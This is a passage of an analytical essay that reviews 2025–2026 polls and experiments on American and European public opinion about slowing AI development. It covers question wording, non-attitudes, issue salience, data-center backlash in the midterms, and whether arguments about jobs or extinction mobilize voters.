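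The institute found the same pattern with local data centers. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban data centers and 21% would allow one. When the alternative included safety and security rules and retraining for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% would allow one.

The standards option probably gained support from its wording, which included preventing people from using AI to create bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. The no-regulation option listed no comparable benefit. The institute also recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for any difference between people who join such panels and people who don't. But both questions about the ban shared this wording and sample, so the contrast between their results is more trustworthy than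 either figure alone.

Other pollsters have used more leading wording. The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite the errors. Respondents favored getting it right by 77% to 23%, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. Few people would choose errors, and we learn little from the figure about what they would give up to avoid them.

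### Losing to China, or missing a cure

Poll questions that mention a possible downside of slowing AI put respondents closer to the position of voters during a campaign. The downside pollsters mention most often is losing ground to China. Fox News reported that in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 voters, eight in ten chose a careful approach over staying ahead of China.

In April 2026 Change Research, a polling firm that works for Democratic and progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between keeping the US lead in AI and having stricter rules, even if these might give China the lead. A majority chose stricter rules, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, despite that risk. The firm had also found a majority for stricter domestic rules in March 2025, when the stated drawback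 was that American companies would compete less well abroad. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to slow China's progress.

These results suggest that most of the public is not like Tom, but some people are, and in America they are more likely to be on the right. In the AP-NORC poll, 45% of adults called competing with other countries on AI highly important. The figure was 63% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats, according to Interfax. Public First found that 2024 Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 44% in favour of a pause and 40% for continuing. Nearly half of them said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Britain and Canada, by contrast, 53% would accept falling behind for the sake of safety, Digi24 reported. A politician who opposed a slowdown because of China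 would find more support among Trump's voters than elsewhere.

Pollsters have focused less on the medical progress that would be lost by slowing AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. CBS News attributed people's reluctance to stop AI partly to such hopes. But someone can expect medical benefits and still want a slower pace, so neither result shows which people would choose if they had to. A harder question would be whether someone with a sick parent would accept getting a treatment five years later in exchange for more safety testing. The nearest equivalent is Public First's choice between a pause and unspecified "significant benefits", where only about half supported a pause.

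### Are these non-attitudes?

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the standard account of how a poll can report an opinion that hardly anyone holds. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people gave different answers from one interview to the next, with little pattern to the changes. Converse concluded that a minority had a fixed opinion and the rest answered more or less at random, because giving an answer felt more polite than admitting they had never thought about the question. He called their answers non-attitudes.

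Researchers look for several signs that people have no view on a question. If many people choose "don't know" when a poll offers it, others are probably guessing when a poll doesn't. People without a view may agree with whatever statement they hear, even if it conflicts with one they already agreed with. Their answers also change when researchers interview them again.

When Pew asked about the pace of AI, it offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, while only 1% of AP-NORC's respondents gave no answer. The share saying "too fast" was almost the same in both polls, and the shares saying "about right" and "too slow" were smaller in Pew's. If many of AP-NORC's "too fast" answers had been guesses, Pew's "too fast" share should have been much smaller. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that people with no opinion about the pace of AI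 tend to say it is fine.

People are much more likely to be unsure about details. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 30% did not know how AI would affect competition with China. Some of this difference may come from how prominently each question offered the option of saying "unsure". But it is also consistent with a public that has decided it wants more done and has not thought much about which level of government should do it.

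The evidence on contradictory answers is thinner. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That sounds close to the ban that only 21% preferred to standards, and at least 48% of voters must have both agreed with the statement and chosen standards over the ban. They may have pictured standards that would enforce the same condition, or they may have agreed because agreeing is easy. Similarly, when Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate plans one at a time, even the less popular kinds, such as those that put innovation first, scored above the midpoint. A cleaner test would ask half the sample whether AI should slow down and the other half whether it should speed up. If majorities agreed with both, that would cast serious doubt on the polls.

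People may also give conflicting answers because they have different things in mind. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven describes a small study in which it asked 500 Americans whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An automated interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only their own use of AI, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among those who mentioned effects on society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. The firm concluded that what people were thinking about determined their answers. But it did not assign people to think about either their own use or society, and people who already disliked AI may have been quicker to bring up society. Even so, a person can find a chatbot useful and also think the industry is reckless, so conflicting answers do not necessarily mean that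 people have no opinion.

Interviewing the same people twice provides the most direct evidence. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026, and calculated the correlation between their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the United States and 0.55 for new data centers in the respondent's area.

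These figures are too high for random answering. The correlation was 0.66 even for a question about behaviour, how often people had used AI in the past month. The 0.64 may overstate how stable opinions are, because it seems to leave out about 150 people who were unsure in one interview or the other, and they are the most likely to have non-attitudes. But it may also understate stability, because vague questions make people with real opinions look changeable, as the political scientist Christopher Achen argued against Converse in 1975. Someone whose view lies between "somewhat negative" and "equally positive and negative" may pick one in March and the other in July without changing her mind.

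The researchers published no correlation for the question closest to this debate, whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. The share saying it had rose only from 65% to 68%, but anywhere from 3 to 67 of every 100 people could have changed their answer. For 67 to have switched, 32 of the original 65 would have dropped the answer and all 35 of the others would have adopted it.

The margin of error allows a better guess at how many people switched, because it grows as more people switch in either direction. On average, individuals' answers moved 3.4 points towards "too little", give or take 3.7. Working backwards from that margin, with an allowance for the survey's weighting, suggests that roughly a quarter of people switched into or out of "too little". If everyone had answered at random in the same proportions, about 45% would have switched. So most people probably kept their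 view for four months, but a sizeable minority did not. A third interview would help to show whether that minority really changed their minds or were guessing. People who changed their minds should mostly keep their new answer, while people who were guessing should keep switching.

### Agreement on direction, not on policy

Polls by different pollsters and sponsors, including some that presented counterarguments, have found majorities who think that AI is moving too fast and that government has done too little about it. Answers to related questions are also too consistent over time to be mostly guesses. So the idea that these majorities are made up of people with no view at all is a poor explanation for the lack of mobilization in the United States. Their support may still be weak, because someone can give the same answer twice and not care enough to act on it. There is too little evidence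 to judge whether weak support explains the lack of mobilization in other countries.

Support for particular policies is much less settled, and voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In Fox News's December 2025 survey, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When Fox asked in May 2026 who should have "a great deal" of responsibility, slightly more named the industry than the federal government, as Balara reported. But a month later, in the AI Policy Institute survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Americans are also almost evenly split on international cooperation, which any lasting slowdown would probably need. In the May poll, 51% wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act alone.

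A candidate who proposes a pause could therefore expect to win the argument with most voters against an opponent who wants no rules. But if the opponent offered mandatory safety standards, many of the same voters would probably prefer those, even if AI went on developing just as fast.

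## How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

A voter could favour mandatory safety standards for AI and still choose a member of Congress because of rent. To find out how common this is, pollsters measure salience, usually in one of three ways. Their 2026 results for AI ranged from 1% to 56%, mainly because they asked different questions.

### Three ways of asking

Gallup (2026) asks people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, then sorts their answers into categories. The question doesn't mention AI, so anyone who names it was probably already worried about it. But the question misses concerns that people would rank third or fifth, and the answers follow the news, so a low figure this month is a poor predictor of next year's. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% named terrorism, and by August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO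 Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share naming any economic problem was 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis, and 9% in July 2020, during the pandemic.

A pollster can instead show people a list and ask which issue matters most to their vote. CBS News (2026) reported that voters in the November 2026 exit polls put the economy first and the state of democracy second. This method is closer to the choice people make in an election, but it doesn't record how they rank their other concerns. A voter who picks the economy might rank AI second or twentieth. The list can also remind people of an issue they would never have named, and they can't choose an issue that isn't on it.

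Some pollsters reduce the first problem by letting people pick more than one issue. In the October 2026 poll that Rowland described, 13% of registered voters put the national debt and government spending among their top three issues out of 21. A month earlier, only 2% had named the debt or deficit in answer to Gallup's open question.

Pollsters can also ask people to rate each issue separately, for example as a very big problem or a small one. This picks up secondary concerns that the other methods miss, but it makes almost everything look important, because people can call any number of problems very big. The table compares ratings from Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) with answers to Gallup's open question in the same month. The categories don't match exactly. Gallup's immigration category, for instance, could include people who object to how the government enforces immigration law.

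| Problem, April 2026 | Rate it "a very big problem" | Name it without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability of healthcare | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | under 0.5% |
| Gun violence | 49% | under 0.5% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |

The two methods even produce different rankings. More people call gun violence a very big problem than illegal immigration, but when people have to think of a problem themselves, over twenty times as many name immigration as gun violence. So even if half the public rates AI as a serious concern, few people may bring it up themselves.

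### Gallup's open question, March to September 2026

Few people bring up AI. The closest category in Gallup's results is "advancement of computers/technology", which never rose above 1% in these seven months.

| % naming each problem, 2026 | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of computers/technology | under 0.5 | 1 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
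| Unemployment/jobs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Energy | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | none | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| High cost of living/inflation | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| The government/poor leadership | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |

In an earlier set of results from Gallup (2026), which goes back to November 2025, the technology category didn't exceed 1% either. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults, so 1% is about ten people, and a handful of respondents could account for the apparent rise between July and August. The figure didn't rise further in September, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

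The category is broader than AI and could include someone worried about smartphones. It could also miss people worried about AI, since Gallup might count "robots taking our jobs" under unemployment and a complaint about data centers under energy. But even if every answer about jobs and energy had been about AI, the three categories together would have totaled only about 2% in September and 4% in June, their highest month. Other answers about AI may have been counted under the cost of living or among the unclassified problems, which made up 5% in September.

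Gallup also accepts more than one answer per person, so someone who named inflation first and AI second would count towards both. The September answers add up to 133%, or about one and a third per person. Very few people seem to name AI even as a second concern.

Low figures here are compatible with concern about AI when pollsters ask about it directly. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults, ending on 4 October, in which half said they were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. Almost as many, 48%, were very concerned about people being unable to find work, a problem that only 1% named to Gallup in September. Concern about gasoline and energy prices was much higher, at 74%, up from 43% in January, before the war with Iran, so these ratings can change quickly when prices rise.

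An issue that only 1% of people name can still have political force. In September, 1% of Americans named abortion, which has drawn large protests and swung elections. Crime and the environment each got 1% too. An issue can matter in politics because a few people care about it intensely, or because many people care about it somewhat less than they care about prices. Answers to the open question will include only a few people from the first group and may include none from the second.

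### What voters said had decided their vote

Two polls taken around the November elections seem to contradict each other. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. But *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%.

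Buchanan gave his figure in a webinar, and Mills's account doesn't include the wording of the question or the other options. The exit poll is much better documented. Nazzaro and Frazin credit it to NBC News, but the polling firm SSRS conducted the interviews for a group that included the major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. A similar figure from another network therefore probably comes from the same interviews and isn't independent confirmation.

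The exit poll's other answers explain most of the gap. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) lists five factors that 79,668 voters rated separately. The shares calling each one crucial or major were 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the Iran war, 73% for immigration enforcement and 56% for AI and data centers. These add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to almost four of the five. AI and data centers came last, as AI did in Cygnal's poll. The percentages differ because voters in the exit poll could call as many factors important as they liked, so Denise would count toward its 56% but not toward Cygnal's 1%.

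The "crucial" answers separate the issues better. More than half of voters called corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). For AI and data centers, the figure was 23%, which is less than half the share for corruption but far more than Gallup's 1% would suggest.

It is unclear how many of those voters had AI in mind. The item is "AI & data centers" in Townhall's list, "data centers" in Nazzaro and Frazin's article, and "AI data centers" in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A voter worried only about electricity bills could call any of these crucial. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers in their communities and had opponents explain their opposition in their own words. They describe the results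 in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Still, CBS News found that the voters who opposed a local data center were those who expected AI to do more harm than good, so people may oppose data centers partly because they are used for AI.

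People may also be wrong about what decided their vote, so it helps to look at whom they voted for. If data centers had decided votes, many Republicans who opposed them should have voted against their party. Most Republicans opposed having a data center in their area, CBS News reports, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, which is consistent with the issue having low salience.

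The researchers writing in The Conversation argue that the issue did help the Democrats. Opponents of data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate over the Republican by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with Democratic support after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But the influence may have run the other way, with some voters who were already angry at President Trump turning against data centers because he had promoted them. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, described the winning coalition as united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. In such an election, an issue can change a few votes without being the main reason for many voters' choices.

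### Urgent compared with what?

In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 77% of voters said federal action on AI regulation was urgent, including 40% who called it "extremely" urgent, Balara reported. Among voters aged 65 and over, 84% called it urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30.

Fox asked about AI alone, so these answers don't measure its salience. A homeowner with a leaking roof, a failing boiler and bad wiring might truthfully call each repair urgent, but a builder still wouldn't know which she would choose if she could afford only one this year. Similarly, a voter may consider several issues urgent but has only one vote for Congress. She may also think the government should deal with AI urgently and feel no need to act herself.

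Unlike Fox, the center-left think tank Third Way compared AI with voters' other concerns. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the results of its July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted with the polling firm GBAO. In the survey, 84% of voters supported safety standards for the most powerful AI models, including 58% who supported them strongly, but the pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half of their concerns. They worried most about online predators harming children, followed by the rising cost of living and scams aimed at the elderly. Similarly, 65% would support pausing data center construction until regulations were ready, but the pause was among the three least popular policies in the survey.

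The threat of China overtaking the United States economically came last. The argument that changed Tom's mind therefore appeals to something voters generally worry about even less than the pace of AI.

The widest gap between belief and priority comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of other voters, a difference that rounding alone could explain. Expecting AI to cause extinction seems to have had almost no effect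 on whether voters listed it as a top issue.

Some of these voters may not really believe it. A respondent can answer "likely" to a startling question without having thought about it, in the way Converse described. Others may believe it but expect it to happen long after the next election, or see nothing that a member of Congress could do. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. If he is right, AI's low rank could change within weeks. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the ruling took away a right people already had, and both sides had spent decades building organizations that could respond at once.

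### Background checks for gun buyers

Background checks on gun buyers are another case where Americans have wanted a stricter law for many years, though most ranked the subject low. Federal law requires licensed gun dealers, but not most private sellers, to check a buyer's record. In polls, 80 to 90 percent of Americans have usually supported extending the checks. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the Senate considered extending them to sales at gun shows and over the internet. The proposal won 54 votes to 46 but failed because it needed 60.

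The usual explanation is that opponents of wider background checks were fewer but cared more. People who put gun rights first were much more likely than supporters of gun control to have given money to a group working on the issue, and some would vote against a senator over guns alone. A small group like this can outweigh a huge majority. Suppose 90% of a state's voters favour wider checks and 2% of them would change their vote over it, which is 1.8% of the electorate. If the other 10% are opposed and 30% of them would change their vote, that is 3%. A senator who sides with the majority would gain 1.8 points and lose 3, a net loss of 1.2 points.

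Intensity is only part of the explanation. In November 2016, Maine and Nevada held referendums on extending background checks for gun sales, so every supporter could easily vote for them without giving up anything else. Nevada's measure passed by less than one percentage point, and Maine's failed by about 52% to 48%. Support must have been weaker than the national polls suggested, at least after opponents campaigned against the details. By contrast, opponents of data centers won nearly all of their local contests in November 2026.

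It is hard to find a similar group of voters who passionately oppose AI regulation. In Whittaker's survey, only 5% of respondents said that AI needed no regulation, and the figure was just 3% among daily users, who are the most favourable to AI. Balara found that 19% of voters would rather promote innovation than protect the public interest, which is a larger group but a much milder position. Whittaker also gives two figures for support for removing state laws that slow innovation, 15% and 37%, perhaps because the lower one counts only strong supporters. Even 15% would be enough to matter if they voted on the issue, but no poll described here shows that they do.

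One reason may be that AI rules threaten less of what people already have. A gun law affects something its opponents own and many of them consider part of who they are. Most proposals to slow AI would not take away today's chatbots. Opposition could intensify among people whose jobs depend on building data centers, or among Trump's supporters if party leaders made resistance to AI rules a test of loyalty.

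For now, the most visible intense opponents are donors, such as the investors behind Leading the Future. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies get their way most easily on subjects that few voters follow, where lobbying and expertise count for more. Once voters pay attention, politicians have more to lose by siding with business. A senator who defied AI donors would face well-funded advertising, but probably few constituents who would vote against her for that reason alone, whereas a senator who defied gun owners faced angry voters as well as a lobby. The AI industry's advantage may therefore depend more on voters' inattention than the gun lobby's did.

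### Low priority and concealment together

There is strong evidence that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. Pollsters with different methods and sponsors have found this, even in surveys where most people say they are worried about AI. But none of these polls compared what people say in private with what they say in front of others, so they can't rule out that some people are hiding their views. For example, a voter could tell an exit pollster that AI was a minor factor because she cared more about inflation, and still keep quiet about the new software at work because she is afraid to criticize it.

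Silence could also partly explain the low ranking. People are less likely to think of a subject that their friends and colleagues avoid, and candidates have little reason to raise one they never hear about. If Ellen's whole office kept quiet about AI, its employees might name it less often to Gallup, even if they all answered honestly. If so, people might also rank AI higher if they felt freer to talk about it.

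It is less likely that many voters hide how they rank AI, for instance by saying "inflation" because "AI" would sound eccentric. In the survey that Jain describes, a quarter of voters told a pollster that AI would probably cause human extinction. People willing to say that were very unlikely to be too embarrassed to name AI as one of their top two issues.

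## Experiments on whether arguments about AI change opinion or action

Campaigners could try to make AI a higher priority for voters by making more arguments about it. Polls can't show whether this would work, because people who have heard many arguments about AI probably already differed from everyone else. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears an argument, so if the groups then give different answers, the argument is the likely cause. Most experiments on AI have measured only what people said afterwards, but one team also gave participants real petitions to sign.

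### Three speeches and three petitions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. The experiment ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, the day before the American presidential election.

The survey randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group of about 3,300 people read nothing, and the other three, of about 2,700 each, read different short speeches by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, he predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, he called the effects uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions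 about the speech correctly before they could continue.

Everyone then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and picked the policies they liked from a list of nine, including stronger regulation, workplace training and a tax on firms that use robots. Next they could choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, each matching one of the speeches, or decline to sign any. The researchers told American respondents that they would send the petitions to the president and every member of Congress.

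None of the speeches or petitions proposed slowing AI development. The pessimistic petition came closest, but it asked leaders to protect workers and secure a "fair and just transition", which a government could attempt without slowing AI companies. Someone who wants a pause might not have thought any of the three petitions worth signing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to arguments over AI and jobs than about how they would respond to a campaign for a slowdown.

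### How little people know about AI

In the group that read nothing, 24% correctly answered that language models such as ChatGPT work by predicting patterns. People guessing at random among the three options would have been right about 33% of the time, so many respondents must have believed one of the wrong answers, that the models replicate the human brain or follow rules written in advance. Only about 12% came within five of the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. Respondents had a reason to try, since a correct answer could earn them a small bonus.

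People who know little about AI can still have real opinions about it, just as a person can want strict rules for medicines without knowing any chemistry. The speeches had similar effects on people who knew little about AI and on everyone else, so ignorance doesn't seem to have made respondents much easier to persuade.

Another question gives a better idea of how many people have no settled view. Before reading any speech, respondents described in their own words how automation and AI were changing jobs. About 37% were pessimistic, 23% gave a balanced answer and 11% were optimistic. The other 29% said they didn't know or gave an answer the researchers' software could not classify.

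### Opinions moved, but willingness to sign did not rise

Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted policymakers to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each speech changed these figures and the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view.

| Speech | Want intervention | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
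| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech persuaded some people that politicians should act, but it did not detectably make them more willing to act themselves. The margin of error on the change in willingness is about 2.5 points, so a rise of 3 points is possible, but one as large as the rise in demand for intervention is very unlikely.

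The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits only the optimistic and balanced speeches. The optimistic speech mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, as one would expect if some readers found the speech convincing. The balanced speech mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition. A campaigner for slower AI would probably sound most like the pessimistic politician, whose speech showed no sign of putting people off signing. Willingness to sign fell most clearly in the United States, by about 5 points after either the optimistic or the balanced speech. In Germany and Italy it fell by 1 to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

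The pessimistic speech had a different effect on people over 65, making them 6.7 points more willing to sign a petition and raising their support for the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Willingness also rose by 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training, a group so large that it must include many pensioners. The researchers examined about a dozen subgroups, so a few effects would have appeared by chance, but the effect among older people is too large to dismiss as chance. Few older people can have been worried about losing their own jobs. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren, or they may have had more time.

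About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining difference between the groups' views on policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's effect if it had persisted in full, but they could easily have missed it if it had shrunk by half.

These results are mixed evidence that opinions are weakly held. A few paragraphs changed some people's answers, but most people's answers did not change at all. When a politician told people that fears about AI were misplaced, demand for intervention fell by less than 3 points. The effects didn't last, which could mean that opinions are weak, but someone with a firm opinion might also waver after a good speech and return to her usual view within weeks. The clearest sign of weak opinions is that the fall in willingness to sign came mostly from people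 who had expressed no definite view at the start.

Low priority explains the pessimistic speech's results more easily. In the earlier example of salience, people began to protest once AI mattered more to them. A speech can make someone think briefly about AI, and even change her mind about what the government should do, without making AI matter more to her than rent.

### From 43% to 3%

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of the petitions, but only 320 people did. That is about 3% of the sample and roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the American population would produce 6.8 million signatures, though a real campaign can't pay every adult to read its petition.

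Part of the drop may come from the design of the survey, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that most people don't care enough to act. The researchers wanted to show the link to Change.org as soon as people agreed to sign. The polling company refused, so the link appeared on the last screen, after several pages of questions on topics such as income, trust in institutions and smartphones. Some people who meant to sign were probably tired by then, or in a hurry to finish. Others may have said yes only because it took no effort. The experiment can't show how many people were in each group, because everyone got the link at the same late point.

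Some people may also have doubted that signing would achieve anything. The researchers did not ask about this, but a petition with a few dozen names is unlikely to influence Congress.

Fear of exposure may also have contributed to the drop, since people were moving from an anonymous survey to a public website. The researchers tried to prevent this fear by adding about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country. That would reassure someone who didn't want to be the only name on the page, but it would do less for someone whose manager could still come across their name.

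By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 9% of those who chose the balanced petition went on to sign it, compared with 6% for the pessimistic petition and 3% for the optimistic one. If people who disliked AI were especially afraid to say so in public, the pessimistic petition should have lost the largest share of its supporters, but the optimistic one did. Respondents to the follow-up survey rated the balanced petition the most "politically correct", so its supporters may have felt less awkward about signing. But any embarrassment seems to have put off AI's enthusiasts more than its critics.

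Respondents to the follow-up also guessed which petition most people had chosen, with a bonus for a correct answer. Respondents, including those who had chosen the optimistic petition, expected the balanced and pessimistic ones to be far more popular. Kuran's account works best when critics believe they are alone, and these critics did not believe that. However, they were guessing about strangers in a survey and might have guessed differently about their colleagues.

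### Dates for job losses and headlines about extinction

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people would care more about the danger if they thought it was close. They ran the experiment in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast.

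The nearer dates did not generally make people more worried. Only the group given the date 2060 was significantly more worried about job losses than the group with no forecast, perhaps because 2060 sounded more believable than 2026. When the researchers combined the three forecast groups, they found a modest increase in concern about unemployment. But the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the forecasts did not increase support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. Of these policies, limiting automation is the closest to slowing AI.

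In three experiments before ChatGPT existed, Zhang similarly found that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (*No Rage Against Machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

These results are evidence against the idea that warnings create urgency. But they don't show that people would stay calm if AI began to take jobs around them, because reading an expert's forecast is very different from watching a colleague lose her job. An unpublished experiment that Battiston and colleagues describe came closer to that experience. Workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation, which affected their support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

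Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examined warnings about existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Some critics argue that these warnings distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Three online experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in style.

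Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

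Warnings about extinction can make people take the possibility more seriously without reducing their other worries about AI. But the published results are about beliefs, and in Jain's survey, expecting extinction hardly affected how voters ranked AI.

### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about jobs and children. The four writers come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand stronger AI regulation. Like Culpepper, they think business lobbies do best when voters aren't paying attention.

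They give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. First, people avoid reminders of death and defend themselves by dismissing the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves faster and faster seems unrealistic. Third, people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

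All three reasons come from general psychology, and the writers did not test any of them on messages about AI. The first is the most doubtful. The replication project Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce a well-known finding about reminders of death, though supporters of the theory disputed its methods. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also became somewhat more inclined to believe the headlines about catastrophe, rather than dismissing them.

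Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them. They cite it as an example of mass communication that mobilized the public, yet it was about a danger to civilization. They reply that the danger was not abstract to many people at the time, because they remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim about death, since the film's viewers were also mortal.

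The strongest evidence in the paper is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

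This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them excellent. But it doesn't measure how many people would act on any of them. The best and worst messages might move 30% and 25% of the public to act, or only 2% and 1%. Nobody in the test signed or sent anything, and there was no control group. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one odd message about an AI therapist, without which the theme would have scored average.

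Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even if jobs are the subject people find most compelling, talking about them may be a poor way to get people to a meeting. Consistent with this, the pessimistic speech about jobs changed what people wanted from the government but not their willingness to sign.

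The advice to talk about concrete harms goes further than the evidence. It rests on the hope that people who mobilize over jobs and children will create demand for broader measures against AI risk, but they may demand something narrower. A parent angry about a chatbot's conversations with teenagers might be content with age limits, and a union might accept a retraining fund. A campaign could then mobilize many people without changing the pace of AI development. Campaigners who talk about extinction would probably attract fewer supporters, but those supporters might be harder to satisfy with such concessions.

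### What has changed since the experiments

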